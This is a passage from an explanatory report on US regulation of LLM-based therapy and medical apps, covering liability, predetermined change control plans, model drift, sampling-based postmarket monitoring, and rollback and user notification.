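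Responsibility is harder to assign in real cases, because a developer, a hospital and a clinician may all be involved. At the FDA's meeting, Clarkson complained that nobody had settled which of them, or the patient, would be responsible once such products were on sale. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm, although misuse by others complicates this. According to the FDA's minutes, Trister said that the organisations deploying the software are usually liable now, because technology companies have nothing like the malpractice system. Trister suggested estimating the risks as insurers do and using contracts in which one party agrees to cover another's losses.

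Vaidya reported that provider groups want makers to be accountable for how their devices perform, and that the groups told the FDA in October 2026 that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association had taken a similar position in 2025, saying that liability should be divided appropriately and that the law should limit doctors' liability for an AI's errors. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents practice administrators, told the US health department that policies shouldn't shift liability for technology developed elsewhere onto medical groups, according to AuntMinnie's *MGMA urges HHS to establish guardrails for AI adoption*.

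These groups have an obvious interest in the answer, but their argument is good for errors inside the software, because a clinic can't inspect an LLM's training. It is weaker for the handoff, since a clinic that buys an app with alerts decides who watches the alerts at night. Chick's proposal to hold licence holders accountable could err the other way, by blaming a counsellor who had no say over staffing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

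Many apps also run on a foundation model that another company built. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raised the possibility of letting model developers file information with the agency to support reviews of products built on their models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to show that it was safe and effective. Ruth's app maker therefore couldn't answer the FDA's questions by pointing to its supplier. Its contract with the supplier would probably determine whether it could recover damages from that company.

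Abrams's fear that companies will use an FDA authorisation as a defence has some basis in law, but the protection depends on the route to market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's design or labelling, but it had found in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't. The law is less settled for De Novo devices. Abrams proposes putting therapy chatbots in the highest-risk class, which would require the strongest evidence before sale but could also give any approved product the strongest protection from lawsuits.

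Even premarket approval doesn't block claims that a company broke the FDA's requirements, provided state law imposes a matching duty. The agency could therefore write response times into an authorisation. If the approved plan required an answer within two minutes and the company had only enough staff to answer within 20 minutes, an injured user would have a much clearer case.

Courts have begun to consider chatbots that the FDA never reviewed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old user's suicide to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about design defects, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death. A court might expect more of an app that offers to treat depression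 than of a companion chatbot like Character.AI.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that its product caused the harm or that it acted carelessly. The standard of care remains unclear, though. Digital Health Insights noted uncertainty about how the FDA's suggested comparison with an average clinician would fit with liability for harm. An average clinician sometimes makes mistakes that a court would call negligent, so software could pass that comparison and its maker could still be liable for what happened to Ruth.

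## Whether a changing system stays within its tested limits

If Ruth's app fails her, a court or regulator will need to know which version she was using, because an app that passed every test in the spring may be running different software by the autumn. The old results apply to the new version only if the two behave alike, and with an LLM nobody can tell that by looking at what changed. Retraining alters numbers that the model uses for everything it does, so it can improve replies on one subject and worsen them on another. Even a small change, such as an instruction to write shorter replies, may lead the model to leave out the sentence that gives the crisis line.

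An update can improve an app's average score while making the app more dangerous for some users. Suppose the first version misses 50 of 1,000 written crisis messages and the second misses 40. The second version could have caught 35 messages that the first missed while missing 25 that the first caught. If most of those 25 imitate older men who joke about death, the update has made the app more dangerous for older men.

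### Where changes come from

Changes to Ruth's own settings are the easiest to control, because the maker can test the fixed limits on them before release.

Other changes reach everyone at once. The maker might retrain the crisis detector, rewrite the model's instructions or loosen a safety filter. The maker chooses the release date, so it can test the new version first.

The foundation model's developer can also change how the app behaves without asking the maker. Many makers access the model over the internet and have no copy of their own. If the developer changes the model overnight, Ruth may get different therapy the next day, and the maker may first learn of the change from her complaint.

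Performance can also drift when nobody changes the software. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the FDA's list of causes includes changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and user behaviour. For example, an insurer might start offering Ruth's app to retired people, who describe despair in words that were rare in the detector's training data. Lenz points out that the federal quality rules require new verification when the design changes after release, but drift can occur without a design change. The maker therefore needs to test the software on fixed dates as well as before each update.

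### The predetermined change control plan

An optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review planned changes once, in advance, instead of through a separate submission for each one. According to Covington, the agency authorised the first PCCP as early as 2020. Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Innolitics' *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) reproduces the December 2024 edition, since replaced, which explains each part in detail. The last column below applies that explanation to Ruth's app, with invented numbers.

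| Part of the plan | What the maker sets out | Example for Ruth's app |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, how often it will happen, whether software makes it automatically, and whether it reaches all users | Staff retrain the crisis detector for all users, at most once every three months |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining method, tests with pass marks, and how users will find out | Release only if the detector catches 95% of 2,000 unseen crisis messages, and 92% in every patient group |
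| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together | A one-point fall in specificity would send counsellors about 1,000 more alerts a week |

If a new version fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and drop the change. The 2024 edition also calls for comparing each new version with the original as well as the one before it, because small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to lower the detector's sensitivity by one percentage point, ten updates could take it from 95% to 85%.

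The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within the same medical conditions and patients. In a webinar on the 2024 edition, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its maker could retrain the software to work 20% faster, because the plan allowed greater speed as long as the software stayed accurate. A new dose of the imaging drug was outside the plan and needed a new submission. A plan for Ruth's app could probably include a better crisis detector, but probably not treating bipolar disorder or admitting 17-year-olds.

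The maker can't rewrite the plan on its own either, since changes generally need FDA review. A company that departs from its plan risks selling an illegal device, which the FDA can ask a court to seize. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a submission.

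### UpDoc's authorised plan

UpDoc, the insulin app, has such a plan. The FDA's public summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five: default values and clinical definitions, references to insulin products, new dosing features, the design and languages of the screens, and new ways of entering data.

Every change must pass all the company's automated tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered data exactly, with no unit conversion errors. Clinical experts review the changes. The company tells users about them through summaries in the app and the clinicians' portal, updated instructions and, for large layout changes, a short guided tour.

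The company is allowed to make some changes that could affect treatment considerably, including changes to the default glucose target, the number of readings in an average, the highest dose a clinician can set and the definitions of symptoms. If Martin's doctor had accepted a default target with an upper limit of 130 mg/dL, and an update had then raised that limit to 145, his average of 143 on days 9 to 11 would no longer have led to a dose increase. He would have stayed at 38 units, below his cap, and his doctor would probably not have got the call on day 14. The dosing rule would still have passed every test, because it would have followed the new target correctly.

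The plan also lets UpDoc add carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, which set a dose according to the current glucose reading, but no change may alter "core clinical decision-making". These terms seem to conflict unless the FDA counts only the existing titration logic as core. The full plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the company would test these features.

A fixed dosing rule can be required to pass every test, but an LLM can answer the same message well nine times and badly the tenth, so its maker would need statistical pass marks and several runs of each test. The public summary lists no replacement or retraining of a language model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA expects changes to generative AI to be hard to specify fully in advance. A maker can promise to replace a model with a newer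 one only if the pass marks cover everything that might get worse, which is difficult for a therapy chatbot.

### When the model's developer makes the change

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how makers should detect and respond to changes in another developer's model, and mentioned contracts and technical controls. A contract can fix the version the maker uses and require the developer to give notice before changing or retiring it. As a technical control, the maker can rerun a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024.

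Neither control keeps an old model available forever. If the developer retires it in June and the replacement fails the crisis tests, the maker of Ruth's app has nothing safe to run in July. The maker could avoid this by using a model whose weights it can download and keep, or by having a scripted version of the treatment ready.

The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential filing for model developers, called a master file. Device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents. Hall Render says the file might include the sources of the training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, and commitments about updates. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared it to a filing about a capsule that several drug companies use.

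The commitments about updates would matter most here, because a file describing a model is little help once the developer has replaced that model. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and medical devices may be a minor market for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Another lawyer, Kayla Cristales, expected the agency to rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change.

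### Ways of monitoring

According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has said that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in everyday use. The maker therefore has to keep checking the device after release, though every method of doing so has gaps.

| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Repeating the original tests | Changes in the users, since the test messages stay the same |
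| Clinicians reading a sample of conversations | Rare failures, and anything the user didn't type |
| Tracking symptoms and escalations by patient group | Harm to people who stop answering, and problems in very small groups |
| Complaints and adverse event reports | Users who die, give up or never realise that the app made a mistake |
| Other AI systems reading every conversation | Errors that the reviewing model shares with the app |

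Repeating the original tests is the quickest way to catch a bad update. If a detector that used to miss 50 of 1,000 crisis messages misses 100 after a change, the maker will know the next morning. But a new model may do well on published test cases because it was trained on them, so the maker should keep some cases secret and write new ones regularly.

The detector's performance needs to be tracked separately for each group of users. Suppose 5% of the people in danger write in Spanish. If the detector's sensitivity for them fell from 95% to 60% and stayed at 95% for everyone else, its overall sensitivity would only fall to about 93%. A drop in the number of escalations could mean that fewer users are in danger or that the app is missing more of them.

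Makers of regulated devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but someone has to notice the possible connection first. The American Hospital Association wants the reporting system to cover AI-specific problems, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, RAPS reported.

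An AI reviewer can read every conversation, which no team of clinicians could do. Suppose the app has 10,000 conversations a week and misses an emergency in 20 of them. A reviewer that catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations should give clinicians about 218 conversations to read, including 18 of the 20. But the maker probably measured the 90% on all emergencies, not just those the app missed. If the reviewer runs on the same foundation model as the app, it may find only four or five of the 20.

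In its paper, the FDA asks whether AI reviewers could help with monitoring, and recognises that makers would have to evaluate those reviewers too. Innolitics suggests that human experts audit the AI reviewer and that a second model check it. The audits should concentrate on emergencies the app missed, and the maker should repeat them whenever the AI reviewer changes.

Not every device needs all of this. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. An LLM therapist qualifies, while an app that plays fixed relaxation recordings doesn't.

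### What a weekly sample can show

Twenty missed emergencies in 10,000 conversations is a rate of 2 in 1,000. If clinicians read a random sample of 300 conversations each week, the chance that the sample includes at least one missed emergency is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. If an update doubles the rate to 4 in 1,000, that chance rises to 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70%.

One week's sample therefore can't show whether the rate has doubled. Clinicians will find at least one missed emergency in almost half of all weeks when the rate hasn't changed, and none in 30% of weeks after it has doubled. If the maker raised an alarm only when the sample contained three or more, it would raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal weeks but would catch a doubled rate in only 12% of weeks.

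Combining several weeks of reviews makes a doubling in the rate of missed emergencies easier to detect, but it is slow. In 20 weeks the clinicians would read 6,000 conversations and expect to find 12 missed emergencies at the old rate or 24 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 19 would detect the doubling about 87% of the time. By then the app would have missed about 400 more emergencies than at the old rate.

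Clinicians can find many more missed emergencies while still reviewing only 300 conversations if they choose ones where missed emergencies are likely. They could choose from conversations with users who have high PHQ-9 scores, conversations where the user stopped replying partway through, and conversations with messages that a deliberately oversensitive filter flagged. For example, these might make up a tenth of all conversations but contain 80% of the missed emergencies.

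| | Random sample of 300 | Targeted sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies expected at the old rate | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Missed emergencies expected at the doubled rate | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Number that raises an alarm | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 2% of weeks | 2% of weeks |
| Chance of detecting the doubling within one week | 12% | 49% |
| Chance of detecting it within four weeks | 40% | 93% |

Clinicians can't tell from the targeted sample how the app performs in the other nine-tenths of conversations. If an update made the app miss emergencies among cheerful users with low scores, clinicians wouldn't notice, because they would never review those conversations. They should spend part of their time on a random sample, even though they will usually find few problems in it.

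### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

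Innolitics, which would gain business from the change, argues for it most forcefully. It says a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring after sale tests the versions people actually use and can find failures nobody predicted. It might also reveal harms, such as extra suicide attempts, that are too rare for any affordable trial to detect, because an app may soon have far more users than a trial.

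The main objection is that patients are then harmed before the maker discovers a problem. Suppose the FDA lets Ruth's app onto the market believing that it misses 2 emergencies in 1,000 conversations, but it actually misses 4. With random samples and an alarm at three, the maker would take about eight weeks on average to find out, and in that time the app would miss about 170 more emergencies than anyone had agreed to accept. With targeted samples, it would take about two weeks, with about 40 extra missed emergencies. People in a trial have at least consented to an experiment, and an independent board can stop it.

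Regulators can require both evidence before sale and monitoring afterward. At the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting, Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen called for both rigorous monitoring and stricter routes to approval for some devices, according to the FDA's minutes.

Monitoring an app after sale can find rare failures, but without a control group it can't show that the treatment works. An app with no effect could produce good-looking figures for years. The FDA should therefore require a controlled trial of benefit before sale and rely on monitoring only for harms too rare for a trial to measure.

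The agency could also limit how many people are exposed while the uncertainty lasts. If the app started with 1,000 conversations a week, clinicians could read all of them, and a doubled rate would cause two extra missed emergencies a week instead of 20. The maker could admit more users once the results were good enough.

The FDA's paper gives the manufacturer the main responsibility for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, institutions and insurers, according to MedTech Dive. A hospital can check software that its own staff use, but nobody does this for an app on Ruth's phone. Her app's maker would be looking for evidence that might force it to stop selling the app, so an outside group should at least choose the samples and see the results.

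### Pausing, reverting and telling users

Monitoring protects users only if a bad result leads to action. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes monitoring plans that include corrective action and that the FDA could review before sale as a risk control. The maker should write its rules then, before it has customers to lose. These would be reasonable ones for Ruth's app:

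| What happens | What the maker does | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| The app fails a nightly crisis test | Returns to the last version that passed | The system does so automatically, and an engineer confirms it |
| A weekly sample raises an alarm | Stops updates and new sign-ups, and has clinicians read 1,000 more conversations within two days | The head of clinical safety |
| The extra reading confirms the problem | Returns to an earlier version and checks on affected users | The head of clinical safety |
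| The app may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Stops adjusting treatment, investigates and reports to the FDA | The head of clinical safety; the FDA can demand more |
| No earlier version is safe or available | Stops treatment but keeps safety plans, crisis buttons and human contact | The chief executive, the head of clinical safety or the FDA |

The head of clinical safety should be able to give these orders without permission from anyone responsible for sales. An alarm in a weekly sample leads first to further review, because about one false alarm a year is likely and changing everyone's treatment has its own risks. After a failed nightly test, the system can go back one version without that review, because doing so for a day does little harm.

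If a company doesn't act, the FDA can order it to stop distributing a device that would probably cause serious harm or death, and to notify health professionals. The agency rarely needs to, because most companies recall products voluntarily. When the FDA hasn't reviewed a wellness app, the company may be the only one watching the app closely enough to know that it should stop distributing it.

To be able to go back to an earlier version, the maker has to keep that version in working order, along with its instructions, filters and foundation model, and practise the switch. It also has to undo the changes the faulty version made to individual users' treatment. If an update moved Ruth to harder exercises, restoring the old software leaves her on them unless the maker also restores her treatment settings. While the maker does this, the app can fall back on its standard course of treatment.

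The law lets the FDA require a change control plan to include notice to users if the device doesn't work as intended. Ruth should get a plain message that between 3 and 9 May the app may have failed to respond properly to messages about suicide, that the maker has restored the earlier version, and that she can speak to someone now. A line in the version history about "improved reliability" wouldn't be enough. Counsellors should phone users whose conversations from that week suggest danger, including those who have since deleted the app.
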